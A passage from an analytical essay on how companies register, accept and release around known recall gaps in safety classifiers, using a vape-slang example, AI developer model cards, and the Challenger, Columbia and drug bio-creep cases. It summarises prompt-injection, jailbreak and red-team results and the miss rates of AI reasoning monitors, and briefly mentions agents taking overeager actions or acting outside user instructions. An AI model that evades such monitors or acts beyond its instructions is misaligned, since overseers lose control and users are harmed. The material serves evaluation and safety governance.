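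In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default on several of its plans, so it reached many people who had never chosen it. A change like this should reopen an entry, because the original reasoning was mainly about users who would otherwise have had no protection. Anthropic gathered new evidence before the change by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study and replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%).

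Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. That is enough to fill the four cells, with manual approval as the old version and auto mode as the new one:

| | Auto mode blocks | Auto mode allows |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocks | 137 | 6 (new misses) |
| Tester approves | 800 (repaired misses) | 110 (persistent misses) |

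The change is clearly an improvement for people who behave like these testers, but it is less clear how many real users do. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and a careful engineer might refuse far more than 13.6%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The August figures don't show whether the original gap has closed. Auto mode missed 11% of the commands in the study, and had earlier missed 17% of the overeager actions. But the study used clearly dangerous commands, while the 52 earlier cases often depended on whether the user had agreed, and Anthropic's August post gives no new result for those cases. An independent test with another mix of cases found a far higher miss rate than any of Anthropic's own.

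Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, provides a better before-and-after comparison. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the attacks that worked. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tested it on a separate set that Anthropic never saw. Anthropic reports that on that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

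If the miss rate on the unseen set also started at 12%, the old version missed 120 of every 1,000 attacks. The update fixed about 60 of these and introduced about 18 new misses. Nearly a quarter of the 78 remaining misses would then be new, and nobody could tell that from the fall in the overall rate. Few companies publish both numbers. Anthropic also warns that 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

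One of the August results is weaker evidence about the classifier than it appears. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads, and none of 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. These were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, so by the rule of three, attacks could still work in up to about 4% of similar scenarios. More importantly, Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all of the attacks without auto mode (only 0.09% succeeded on average), so the classifier had almost nothing left to catch.

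The protections around auto mode also differ between customers. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes engineers at the robotics company Nuro who forbid the most dangerous commands outright, and one at the payroll company Gusto who checks every step by hand when he works on live infrastructure. Anthropic can't count on these measures when it judges the gap for all its users. Each customer would need its own entry, with the vendor's miss rate and the customer's protections.

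Unlike the slang entry, Anthropic's account includes no name for the person who accepted the gap, no expiry date and no list of events that would reopen the decision. Anthropic may keep these internally.

### OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images

The model card for the image classifier OpenAI released in November 2026 breaks performance down by demographic group and shows a serious gap. In it, Rodriguez and colleagues report that the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. It therefore missed 38.7% of the images tagged as showing Black children, about 2.5 to 4 times the miss rates for the other groups (9.7% to 15.5%).

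Rodriguez and colleagues add that the figures apply to real children only if the test images resemble real cases, and that American racial categories do not measure what people look like. Outsiders can't easily check this resemblance, because possessing images from real cases is a crime in most countries. OpenAI got controlled access to material from past cases through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US nonprofit. The developer's description of the test set matters even more when nobody else can rerun the test.

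Kumari reported that the new classifier finds roughly as many abusive images as OpenAI's existing tool, but it could still find more abuse of some groups of children and less of others. To learn whether the new classifier caused such a gap, OpenAI would have to run both tools on the same images and compare the results group by group.

A protection can look relevant to such a gap without covering it. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that an organisation can use the classifier only if it can review and report flagged images. This requirement protects people from false accusations but does not catch images the classifier fails to flag, so an entry should not list it as a protection against misses.

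Publishing the figures makes the disparity a known gap, but Rodriguez and colleagues don't treat it as acceptable. They praise OpenAI for disclosing it and say the company should investigate the causes and show improvement.

### How much developers disclose

Most model cards contain far less. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. About three quarters had a section on training, but fewer than a fifth had one on limitations. Many of those models are hobby projects, so the share among deployed safety classifiers could be quite different. These figures also show only whether a card had a section, not how good the section was.

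A limitations section can be accurate but lack the detail needed for an entry in a register of known gaps. OpenAI's *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* lists two limitations of its open safety models. One is that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform them, and the other is the time and computing power the models need. Neither identifies a slice of inputs on which recall is low. The report gives the larger model an F1 score of 82.9% on one public test, which could mean a recall of 75% with a precision of 93%, or the reverse, so a company worried about misses would also want the recall figure.

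Companies have an understandable reason to keep quiet, which Rodriguez and colleagues identify as fear of criticism and legal liability. Because other makers of child-safety classifiers publish no cards, OpenAI takes the criticism for a problem that its competitors may share. As long as publication is voluntary, companies benefit from staying silent.

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, apart from the smallest companies, to report at least once a year on their automated moderation. They must give indicators of its accuracy and its "possible rate of error", and describe any safeguards. The largest platforms must also break the accuracy indicators down by official EU language, which is at least a rough division into slices.

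The article does not specify which errors to count. A platform could report how many of its automated removals users had successfully appealed, which measures false alarms but not misses, since nobody appeals against a harmful post that stayed up. A regulator who wanted the register's figures would have to ask for recall by kind of harm as well as by language, along with the test set and the interval.

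### What to withhold

The main argument against publishing a gap is that it helps people evade the classifier. If the company published its 40 slang terms next to a recall of 60%, anyone who wanted to sell vapes to teenagers would know which terms to use. Publishing example messages that got through, the exact threshold, or the prompts that defeat a monitor would carry the same risk.

In ordinary software, a researcher who finds a security hole commonly tells the maker first and publishes after a fix or a deadline. This arrangement works badly for recall gaps because some have no fix. If the company waits until it has closed the slang gap, it may never publish anything, and schools and parents will keep assuming the filter works.

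People who exploit a gap tend to know about it already. Teenagers who write in coded slang, for example, can see that their messages get through. Keeping a gap completely secret therefore mostly hides it from the customers, parents and researchers who could respond to it. This argument is weaker for rare, severe harms, where a single newcomer with the right hint could do great damage.

A summary figure reveals much less than an example does. Anthropic published its miss rates and a general explanation of them without printing the attacks that Apollo found. Kumari reports that OpenAI also gives only vetted organisations access to its image classifier. Outsiders who read that a classifier has a gap but can't test images against it will find it much harder to work out a way to evade it.

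The Digital Services Act offers a model for the remaining cases. When the largest platforms publish their risk assessments and audit reports, they may remove details that would create serious security weaknesses or harm users, but they must send regulators the complete version with their reasons for each removal. Even where no law requires it, a company could treat its gap register in much the same way by showing the full entries to an outside auditor.

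For the slang slice, the public version could state that the classifier catches about 60% of teenagers' coded messages about vapes, with an interval of 52% to 68%, and that the company has accepted this until April 2027. The list of terms, the 150 messages and the threshold would stay in the internal version. The sentence about slang outside the list would stay there too if the company thinks publishing it would encourage people to invent new terms, although most teenagers will probably do so anyway.

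## How do known gaps enter the decision to release?

The register lists the slang gap as accepted until April 2027. The company still has to decide whether to release the candidate, version 5, which catches five more harmful messages than version 4 overall but does much worse on self-harm. The company needs release criteria, the written conditions that every candidate must meet, and it should set them before anyone sees the results.

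A company can set three main kinds of criterion for recall: a minimum for each slice, a limit on how far recall may fall below the released version's, and a limit on how far it may fall below a fixed reference. A company that uses only one will let some bad candidates through.

### A minimum for each slice

Suppose the company requires at least 80% recall in every slice. Version 5 fails on slang, where it catches 60%, but passes on self-harm, where it catches 82%, even though version 4 catches 96%. If this were the only criterion, the company would block version 5 over a gap it inherited from version 4 and overlook the drop in self-harm recall that the update caused. If the company lowered the minimum to 60% so that version 5 could pass on slang, recall on self-harm could fall from 96% to 60% without blocking a release.

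A minimum is still useful, because a company that only compares versions will never find out that all of them are too weak. It works best when each slice has its own minimum, set higher for worse harms.

The company also has to decide whether the minimum applies to the measured recall or to the bottom of its confidence interval. Version 5 caught 82 of 100, which gives an interval from about 73% to 88%, so it would pass if the minimum applied to the measured recall and fail if it applied to the bottom of the interval. It would have to catch 88 of the 100 for the whole interval to be above 80%.

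### Limits on losses

Now suppose that recall may not fall by more than three points from the released version in any slice, and that the whole confidence interval for the change must lie within this limit (a non-inferiority margin). Even with no new misses, a slice of 100 messages only just meets this limit, so the company can't make it much tighter. Version 5 clearly fails on self-harm. It passes on slang because it catches every slang message that version 4 catches. But a slice with recall of 10% would also pass at every release if its recall stayed at 10%.

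Small losses can also add up. A classifier that lost two points at each of five releases would fall from 96% to 86% without breaking the three-point limit. If the company also compared each candidate with the original 96%, it would stop the second release, which would be four points down.

A fixed reference can also hide a loss if the classifier has improved a lot since the reference version. Suppose the company uses version 3, the oldest version that still runs, as its reference. Version 3 catches 70 of the 100 self-harm messages, version 4 catches 96, and version 5 catches 82. Version 5 passes, even though it loses more than half of version 4's improvement. The company could prevent this by raising the reference to 96% after releasing version 4, but it should first confirm that figure on fresh messages. Catching 96 of 100 is consistent with a true recall of anywhere from about 90% to 98%,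 and if the 96% was partly luck, later candidates would look worse than they are.

### Applying all three

The table shows how the criteria apply to the running example if version 3 catches 705 of the 750 other messages and version 5 catches all 88 of the slang messages that version 3 catches.

| Harmful messages | Version 3 | Version 4 (released) | Version 5 (candidate) | At least 80%? | Within 3 points of version 4? | Within 3 points of version 3? |
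|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In coded slang | 58.7% | 60% | 60% | No | Yes | Yes |
| About self-harm | 70% | 96% | 82% | Yes | No | Yes |
| All others | 94% | 95.2% | 97.7% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 86.3% | 90% | 90.5% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A classifier that flagged every message would meet all three criteria, so the company also needs a limit on false alarms. Versions 4 and 5 each raise 300 false alarms in the test, so version 5 would meet any limit that version 4 meets.

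The register already contains an exception for the slang failure. The head of youth safety accepted the gap for stated reasons, which waives the 80% minimum for that slice until April 12, 2027. The limits on losses still apply, so nobody could use the exception to release the candidate that catches only 75 slang messages.

Before relying on the exception, someone has to check that it hasn't expired and that none of the events that would reopen the entry has happened. The second check is harder. If the exception passes both, the slang gap doesn't block version 5.

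If the acceptance had expired, version 5 would fail the minimum. But blocking it would not protect teenagers any better, because version 4 has the same gap and would stay in service. When an acceptance expires, the company should therefore also decide how to handle the version in use, for example by adding another protection. Otherwise it could leave an unaccepted gap in place for as long as it released nothing new.

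The recall loss on self-harm has no exception, so it blocks the candidate. Someone could write an exception now, much as OpenAI gave reasons for releasing GPT-5.3 Instant despite two acknowledged regressions, but they would be writing it after seeing the results and with a release waiting. If users send 5,000 messages a month about self-harm that the classifier should flag, the exception would allow about 700 more misses a month. That would be hard to justify while a version without the problem is already running.

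The rise in total recall doesn't help with either decision. The slang slice contributes nothing to the rise. On net, version 5 catches 14 fewer self-harm messages and 19 more of the others. It is worse overall if missing a self-harm message does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as missing one of the others, assuming real traffic has the same mix as the test. Most people would probably put the ratio much higher if the other messages were mainly spam, and perhaps lower if they were mainly threats of violence.

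### Ship, hold, repair or route

Instead of releasing version 5 as it is, the company can keep version 4, have the engineers repair version 5, or release version 5 but continue to send messages about self-harm to version 4.

| Option | Slang messages caught | Self-harm messages caught | Others caught | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship version 5 | 90 | 82 | 733 | 905 |
| Hold, and keep version 4 | 90 | 96 | 714 | 900 |
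| Route self-harm messages to version 4, with perfect routing | 90 | 96 | 733 | 919 |
| Repair version 5 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Holding back version 5 is the safe choice for people at risk of self-harm, but for every 1,000 harmful messages like those in the test, version 4 misses 19 about other harms that version 5 would have caught. Those misses may be tolerable for a few weeks but not for a year.

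A repair could keep the gains and remove the loss. The engineers can start by looking for something in common among the 16 self-harm messages that only version 4 catches. After the repair, they will have to test every slice again, with fresh self-harm messages, because the repaired classifier may have lost detections somewhere else.

Routing looks best in the table only because its figure is based on perfect recognition of self-harm messages. In practice the company would need another classifier to recognise them, and that classifier would also miss some. If it recognised 80 of the 100 self-harm messages, and its misses were independent of the other classifiers' misses, the company would catch about 93 of the 100. If the 20 it failed to recognise included all 16 that version 5 newly misses, routing would recover none of those 16. Such overlap is a real risk because a message that one new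 model fails to recognise as self-harm may well be hard for another, particularly if engineers trained both on the same data.

The company can test routing by running the combined system on the 1,000 messages and sorting the results into the same four cells. It should also check for false alarms on harmless messages about grief or suicide prevention, which routing would send to version 4. If routing restores most of the lost detections, it is a good stopgap while the engineers work on a repair. It means maintaining two classifiers, so the company should set a date for ending it. If routing doesn't work, the company should hold the release.

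### Reasons for accepting what remains

Developers of large AI models have to argue that their safeguards as a whole are good enough, with classifiers as one layer among several. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI asked whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe biological and chemical harm. Its staff set out the evidence in an internal report, and the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that they did. In the public card, OpenAI lists risks that remain and gives its reasons for tolerating them. One is the risk that users collect dangerous knowledge piece by piece, which the first section discussed. These are the others, with evidence that could test each reason:

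| Remaining risk | OpenAI's reason for tolerating it | Evidence that would test the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone finds a new universal jailbreak after launch | Finding one is hard, people who try may be banned, and OpenAI expects to discover and fix those that become public | Time from discovery to repair |
| Experts disagree about where the policy should draw the line, so some high-risk content gets through | The policy is cautious, and refusing harmless questions is the more likely mistake | The share of disputed cases that the monitor lets through |
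| Users briefly see forbidden information in the agent's visible working | The information is unlikely to be detailed enough to do harm | Expert grading of what appeared |
| Vetted customers with looser restrictions misuse them or fail to protect their access | OpenAI checks applicants and sets strict conditions | Audits of those customers |

The reason for tolerating disputed cases is weak, because a monitor can be too strict on some questions and too lenient on others. OpenAI's reasoning monitor missed about a sixth of the dangerous content on its hard test, and about a third of what it flagged was allowed content.

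OpenAI has better support for its view that jailbreaks are hard to find. Sixteen testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded the company's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI either fixed these problems or decided after review that the content was allowed. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested the agent for 40 hours and found three weaknesses that let attacks past some layers of safeguards but not all. It also warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure.

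OpenAI set a minimum recall of 0.95 for the fast topical classifier but reports no minimum for the reasoning monitor. Readers therefore can't tell what monitor recall would have been low enough to stop the release.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) makes a similar argument about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's policy at the time required the company to have safeguards that made it "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its models. Anthropic considered a precise numerical target infeasible and interpreted the standard as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely paths to a weapon. It then went through seven ways someone might get the help they needed and explained why it thought the safeguards were sufficient. Of these, it worried most about a highly effective universal jailbreak that anyone could find online.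 It predicted that such a jailbreak would generally be available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

Anthropic also said its protection was weaker against threats that need only a little help from a model and against routes to a weapon other than the ones it had focused on. It judged both less likely and said that, as it interpreted the standard, it did not need strong assurance against them.

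Anthropic can be criticized for deciding what the standard meant in the same document in which it claimed to have met it. To its credit, it also described stricter interpretations, and its prediction about jailbreaks is specific enough to be proved wrong. Version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite of the policy, took effect in February 2026, so the 2025 report shows how Anthropic argued under the old rules.

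The report also includes low figures that may not reflect gaps. Anthropic's classifiers blocked only 64.6% of the items in WMDP, a public set of questions related to weapons of mass destruction, and 72.3% of those in a virology test. Anthropic had not expected them to block everything, because both tests omit the most dangerous material. In Anthropic's own trial about planning an attack, the classifiers blocked 100%. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but the company doesn't give the share of unblocked items that were harmless, so some may be real misses.

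### Whether readers can tell old gaps from new ones

A reader of the ChatGPT agent card cannot tell the monitor's old misses from its new ones. OpenAI gave a single recall figure for the whole hard test, though it could have reported how many of the earlier version's misses remain in the current version. It also gave no score for the earlier version on the borderline cases, where new misses could have shown up.

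Anthropic compared its release candidate with an earlier system that had withstood thousands of hours of expert testing, which makes the earlier system a kind of fixed reference. On a set of prompts from a bug bounty (a programme that pays people to find weaknesses), the earlier system scored 93.1% and the candidate 98.3%. If these scores are the shares of prompts blocked, the candidate missed 1.7% of the set. New misses are then at most 1.7% of the set, and prompts that the earlier system missed but the candidate blocked are at least 5.2%.

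The comparison probably favours the candidate, because people had aimed the prompts at an early version of the classifiers. Anthropic also had to make its production classifiers smaller than the system the experts had tested and give them a lower target for false alarms. It concedes that this may make them less robust, so the earlier system's record is only indirect evidence about the candidate.

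Anthropic reports another experiment in which retraining on variations of known attacks cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%, but raised the rate of false alarms on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. So the update newly blocked at least 3.6% of those questions.

The GPT-6 Astra card compares versions in several ways, none of which separates old misses from new ones. OpenAI writes that its reasoning monitor performed comparably to GPT-5.5 in offline tests, presumably meaning the monitor it used with that model. Two monitors can have similar scores but miss different conversations. OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 between the two models, and if the monitor improved with that release and then got worse again, a comparison with GPT-5.5 would not show it.

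OpenAI also reports that it found "no material regressions" on the historical jailbreaks it tested. This is reassuring evidence that old weaknesses haven't returned, although OpenAI doesn't define "material" or say how many jailbreaks it tried. It is much weaker evidence about weaknesses that only Astra has. OpenAI searched for those separately, found additional jailbreaks and put mitigations in place. It doesn't report whether these jailbreaks also worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. If they did, they were old gaps that nobody had tested for.

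The most informative comparison in the card comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested Astra together with its safeguards. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2%. If both models received the same requests, Astra refused at least 16.7% that Sol had answered, and answered at most 17.1% that Sol had refused. The share of harmless requests that got through fell from 99% to 95.3%, so on the same assumption Astra refused at least 3.7% that Sol had answered. Astra was clearly better at refusing in this test, but the results don't show whether the requests it still wrongly answers are mostly ones that Sol also answered.

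Accepted limitations are easier to tell from regressions when a safeguard has no predecessor. With Astra, OpenAI introduced a monitor that looks for signs that the model is acting outside a user's instructions. OpenAI doesn't use it on one of its programming interfaces, because the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there. On some other requests, the monitor can send an alert but can't pause the conversation automatically. These limits can't be regressions in the monitor, since customers had no earlier version of it.

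### What official guidance asks

EU and UK guidance is mainly about how much risk remains at release, so a gap doesn't become acceptable just because it is old.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to setting criteria for acceptable systemic risk, meaning severe risk on a large scale, and are supposed to go ahead with a model only when every systemic risk meets them. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies choose the acceptable level themselves. They have to define it in advance and in measurable terms, which prevents them from adjusting it to suit a particular release.

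According to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, companies also have to consider how much safety margin they have, given any gaps in their testing and the chance that people will get around the safeguards. A known recall gap is relevant to both concerns, because the company knows its size only roughly and people can exploit it.

The vape slang gap is far too minor to fall under the Code, but a margin applies to it equally. Suppose the head of youth safety will tolerate up to 4,500 misses a month. The estimate of 4,000 is below her limit, but its confidence interval extends to 4,800. If she wants a margin, she can't accept the gap until the team measures it more precisely or reduces it.

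A company can still follow the Code and choose a lax limit, as long as it does so early. MIRI (2024), a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argued in comments on US guidance that developers should not be the only ones to set such thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that new laws increasingly rely on safety frameworks that companies write themselves, which makes it more important that others help set the thresholds.

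The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps. A developer first states what its safeguards must achieve, ideally naming the people they must stop. It then lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans when to reassess them, and decides whether the evidence and the plan together are sufficient. Outsiders should either gather some of the evidence or assess it. The institute also sees value in letting relevant third parties criticise the developer's justification and in publishing a version with sensitive details removed.

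The first step makes it harder to accept a gap quietly. If a company writes that its filter must prevent people from selling vapes to teenagers, and the filter catches 60% of messages that try to do so, the company has not met its own requirement. It has to improve the safeguards or openly state a weaker requirement. The final decision also includes a reassessment plan, so a company has not completed the decision if it accepts a gap without setting a date to test it again.

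None of this tells a company how much risk is too much, or how to get from a miss rate to an amount of harm. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, who include staff from the institute, propose a method for the second problem. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their example works roughly as follows:

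1. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests.
2. Paid testers try to get the protected AI assistant to fulfil them, and the developer records how long each success takes. It adds time for obstacles it tested separately, such as account bans.
3. The developer estimates how much time attackers would be willing to spend and how likely they would be to succeed, both with the assistant and without it. The difference is the risk that the assistant adds.
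4. If that risk is above a set threshold, the developer does not release the assistant.
5. After release, the testers keep looking for weaknesses, and the developer acts before the estimated risk reaches the threshold.

The fifth step requires a forecast that risk will stay below the threshold for at least as long as the developer needs to fix a problem, even if the safeguards suddenly stop working. Clymer and colleagues use one month as a placeholder for that time.

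This method weighs a known gap by how much time it saves an attacker. A slice with 60% recall might add hardly any risk if the requests in it are useless without others that the classifier catches, but it might undermine the whole argument if everything dangerous fits into that slice. The method treats old and new gaps the same, so a developer that used only this method could release an update that made its safeguards much worse, as long as the risk stayed below the threshold. To prevent that, the developer would also need a limit on how much worse an update can make them.

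Probably no one can estimate these quantities well for rare catastrophes. The method depends partly on surveys of experts, and in the same month Anthropic wrote that it was not feasible to make confident numerical statements about catastrophic risk from such weapons. A numerical limit is much more realistic for common harms, because the company in the running example can count missed messages in a sample and ask moderators what happened afterwards.

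### Who should sign the acceptance

The engineers who built the classifier know best why it misses slang and what a fix would require. They also want their work released, and accepting a gap saves them from having to close it. They should measure the gap and propose accepting it, but someone else should approve that decision.

In the running example, the signer is the head of youth safety, who answers for harm to teenagers and will have to explain the decision if it goes wrong. She also needs the authority to refuse, and her signature means less if her manager's bonus depends on the launch.

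An independent signatory who doesn't understand the measurements may approve whatever the engineers propose. Others may refuse too often, because people will blame them for a harm they allowed but rarely for a useful release they delayed. The head of youth safety should therefore see the harm from waiting next to the harm from the gap, including the 19 messages in every 1,000 that version 4 misses in the other categories.

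She also depends on the engineers' figures, so a third person should check them. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Safety Assessment for Facilities and Activities* similarly requires nuclear operators to carry out and document a safety assessment, have it independently verified, and then submit it to the regulator. A classifier company can copy the independent check even if it has no regulator to report to. The checker would rerun both versions on the stored messages and relabel a sample of them.

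Large AI developers divide the work in a similar way but keep the decision inside the company. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. This keeps the engineers from approving their own work, but the people who decide are also responsible for the company's revenue. In 2025 Anthropic gave a similar role to an executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Before Anthropic released a substantially different model, this officer had to consider whether the argument for the safeguards still held. If a change in circumstances could weaken that argument, the officer had to investigate and take corrective action within 30 days.

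More serious gaps need approval from more senior people. A department head can reasonably accept a gap in detecting messages about vapes. If the classifier misses messages from adults arranging to meet children, the decision should go to the top of the company after an outside specialist has reviewed it. A start-up with three employees can't separate all these roles, but it can at least have someone other than the person who trained the candidate classifier sign off. If a platform licenses its classifier from a vendor, the platform has to sign off, because the vendor doesn't know who the platform's users are or what other protections they have.

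## What goes wrong when a persistent miss is treated as normal?

The company's acceptance of the slang gap expires on April 12, 2027. A lack of complaints by then would be weak evidence that the gap is harmless, because nobody follows up on messages that nobody flagged. But if the head of youth safety hasn't heard of any teenager who came to harm because of a missed message, it will be easy to sign for another six months. After a few renewals, hardly anyone at the company will think of the gap as a problem.

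### Challenger

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber rings called O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had known for years that gas was eroding the rings, although the design allowed for no erosion. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how they tried to solve the problem, for instance with heat-resistant putty. Because the shuttle kept returning safely, NASA came to regard the O-rings as an acceptable risk.

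The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance in her 1996 book about the launch decision. Departures from a norm, here a safety requirement, gradually become ordinary to the people who work with them. In each cycle she describes, engineers found damage, NASA formally acknowledged the danger, the engineers reviewed the evidence, NASA formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. When the next damage appeared, they compared it with what they had accepted last time instead of with the original design, so the standard fell a long way without anyone deciding to lower it.

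According to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a summary of Vaughan's book, she found that NASA managers had broken no rules and had not understood the danger. Many people had assumed that the managers knowingly risked the crew's lives. Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes a passage in which managers and engineers together arrived at a view of the joints that "allowed them to carry on as if nothing was wrong". A gap register may not prevent the same problem, because NASA also had reviews, written reasons and formal acceptances.

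### Columbia and "in-family" damage

Seventeen years later, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and another crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces how NASA had come to tolerate foam strikes. The original requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the shuttle. Yet debris damaged the shuttle on every flight, and photographs show foam coming off on 65 of the 79 missions for which NASA had images.

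| Date | What happened | How NASA treated it |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Debris hits Columbia on the first shuttle flight, and more than 300 tiles need replacing | Engineers say they would have struggled to clear the flight if they had known |
| 1983 | First known loss of a large piece from the bipod ramp, a foam wedge near the front of the tank | An anomaly to resolve before the next flight, closed after repairs to the tiles |
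| 1992 | A ramp piece of about 26 by 10 inches comes off | One office calls it an "accepted flight risk", another says it is not a safety issue |
| 1993 | Debris damages a large area of tiles | "In-family" |
| October 2002 | Ramp foam hits a booster rocket | An "action" to find the cause, without the usual anomaly status |
| January 2003 | Ramp foam hits Columbia's wing | A maintenance concern |

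NASA defined an in-family problem as one it had experienced, analysed and understood. Foam strikes met only the first condition. The board found large gaps in NASA's knowledge of why foam came off, and the board's tests ruled out some of the mechanisms NASA had blamed. NASA's definition of an accepted risk also required the circumstances to be unlikely to recur, which was untrue of foam. People were supposed to analyse a problem before applying either label, but in practice they used the labels instead of doing the analysis.

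After the strike in October 2002, NASA managers held a review to decide whether the next shuttle could fly. They saw slides describing the tank as safe, "with no new concerns (and no added risk)", and the chance of losing ramp foam as no higher or lower than on previous flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board points out that this also meant the chance was "just as high as it was on previous flights".

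A release note that reports no regression has the same weakness, because it compares two versions without showing whether either is good enough. OpenAI found that the monitor for GPT-6 Astra performed comparably to GPT-5.5 in offline tests, which could be true even if both monitors were weak.

### How far the comparison goes

Classifier teams can repeat NASA's reasoning mistakes. They can take the lack of a disaster as evidence of safety, compare each version only with the last one, and call a gap "known" when all they know is that it exists. The slang gap in the running example is better understood than the foam was, since someone has measured it and estimated the harm. But if the team copies those figures from one renewal to the next without checking them, it will be much closer to NASA's position.

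NASA required that the tank shed no dangerous debris, so each strike was a deviation, whereas a single classifier miss is not, because no one expects a classifier to catch everything. But the level of recall that the company considers adequate, such as the 80% minimum in the running example, can drift. A company that never wrote down such a level will find it hard to notice that its expectations have fallen.

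A company can also learn about its gaps much faster than NASA could. By 2003 NASA had flown 113 missions and knew of only a handful of losses from the ramp, whereas a company can label a few hundred messages in a week. It can switch back to an old classifier within hours if the new one proves worse.

Other differences make classifiers harder to manage. People who want to get messages past a filter learn where it is weak, whereas foam strikes on the shuttle involved no adversary. The loss of a shuttle also forces an investigation, but harm from missed messages is spread among strangers who may never know a classifier was involved. A company could therefore tolerate a serious gap for ten years without any event that makes it look again.

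Both shuttle cases also come from inquiries into disasters. NASA must have accepted many other risks that never hurt anyone, and those received less study. The two accidents show how tolerating a known problem can end in disaster, but not how often it does.

### The moving baseline

Suppose a classifier has 95% recall, and the company allows each new version's recall to be up to one percentage point lower than the last. If every version drops by the full point, recall falls to 87% after eight releases.

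| Release | Recall | Misses per 1,000 harmful messages | Increase in misses since the previous release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original version | 95% | 50 | – |
| First update | 94% | 60 | 20% |
| Fourth update | 91% | 90 | 12.5% |
| Eighth update | 87% | 130 | 8.3% |

The number of misses has grown 2.6-fold, although every release met the rule. Each new loss also looks less alarming than the last, because it adds ten misses to a larger total. When the team tests a ninth update against the eighth, it will label as persistent any of the 130 misses that remain, since the eighth version has them too. The original version would have caught at least 80 of those 130 messages.

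Statistical tests do little to catch a gradual loss of recall if the team only compares each version with the one before it. In a test of 1,000 harmful messages, an update that lowers recall by one percentage point might miss 28 messages that the previous version caught and catch 18 that it missed. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.18 for this difference. If eight updates in a row had this result, the team would report no significant change each time. Comparing the eighth update with the original would show a net loss of 80 messages, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

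Comparing against a fixed reference reveals the decline. But the saved test messages will become less like current traffic, so the company also needs to run the original version on a fresh sample.

### The same drift in medicine

Medical researchers call this kind of decline bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug that passes a non-inferiority trial becomes the standard for the next one. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, warns that such small losses may go undetected across generations of drugs.

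The allowed loss in each trial can be large. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* explains that regulators typically aim to preserve at least half of the existing drug's effect. If each new drug kept exactly half of its predecessor's effect, the third replacement would have an eighth of the original drug's effect.

Regulators prevent this by tying the margin to trials that compared the original drug with a placebo. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft for consultation, gives an example in which earlier trials put a drug's advantage over placebo between 10 and 16 points. The regulator takes the lower figure, 10, and a margin of 4 then preserves at least 60% of that advantage. For a classifier, however, the equivalent of a placebo is no classifier at all, which is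 a very low standard. The draft also says that the best available treatment is usually the most useful comparator when researchers want to know how a new drug compares with existing ones.

Careless trials make bio-creep more likely. If patients switch to the other group's drug, the groups' results become more alike. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that when 10% of participants switch, the chance of wrongly accepting a worse drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. A classifier team would have a similar problem if most of its test messages were easy enough for any version to catch. A worse candidate would look about as good as its predecessor, so the team would be more likely to approve it.

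Bio-creep is a well-founded worry, but it doesn't always happen. The US Government Accountability Office looked for it in drugs submitted for approval between 2002 and 2009 and found no evidence, according to FDA Law Blog's *GAO Issues Report on Non-Inferiority Studies* (2010). But developers can update software far more often than drug companies can replace a drug, so losses have more chances to add up.

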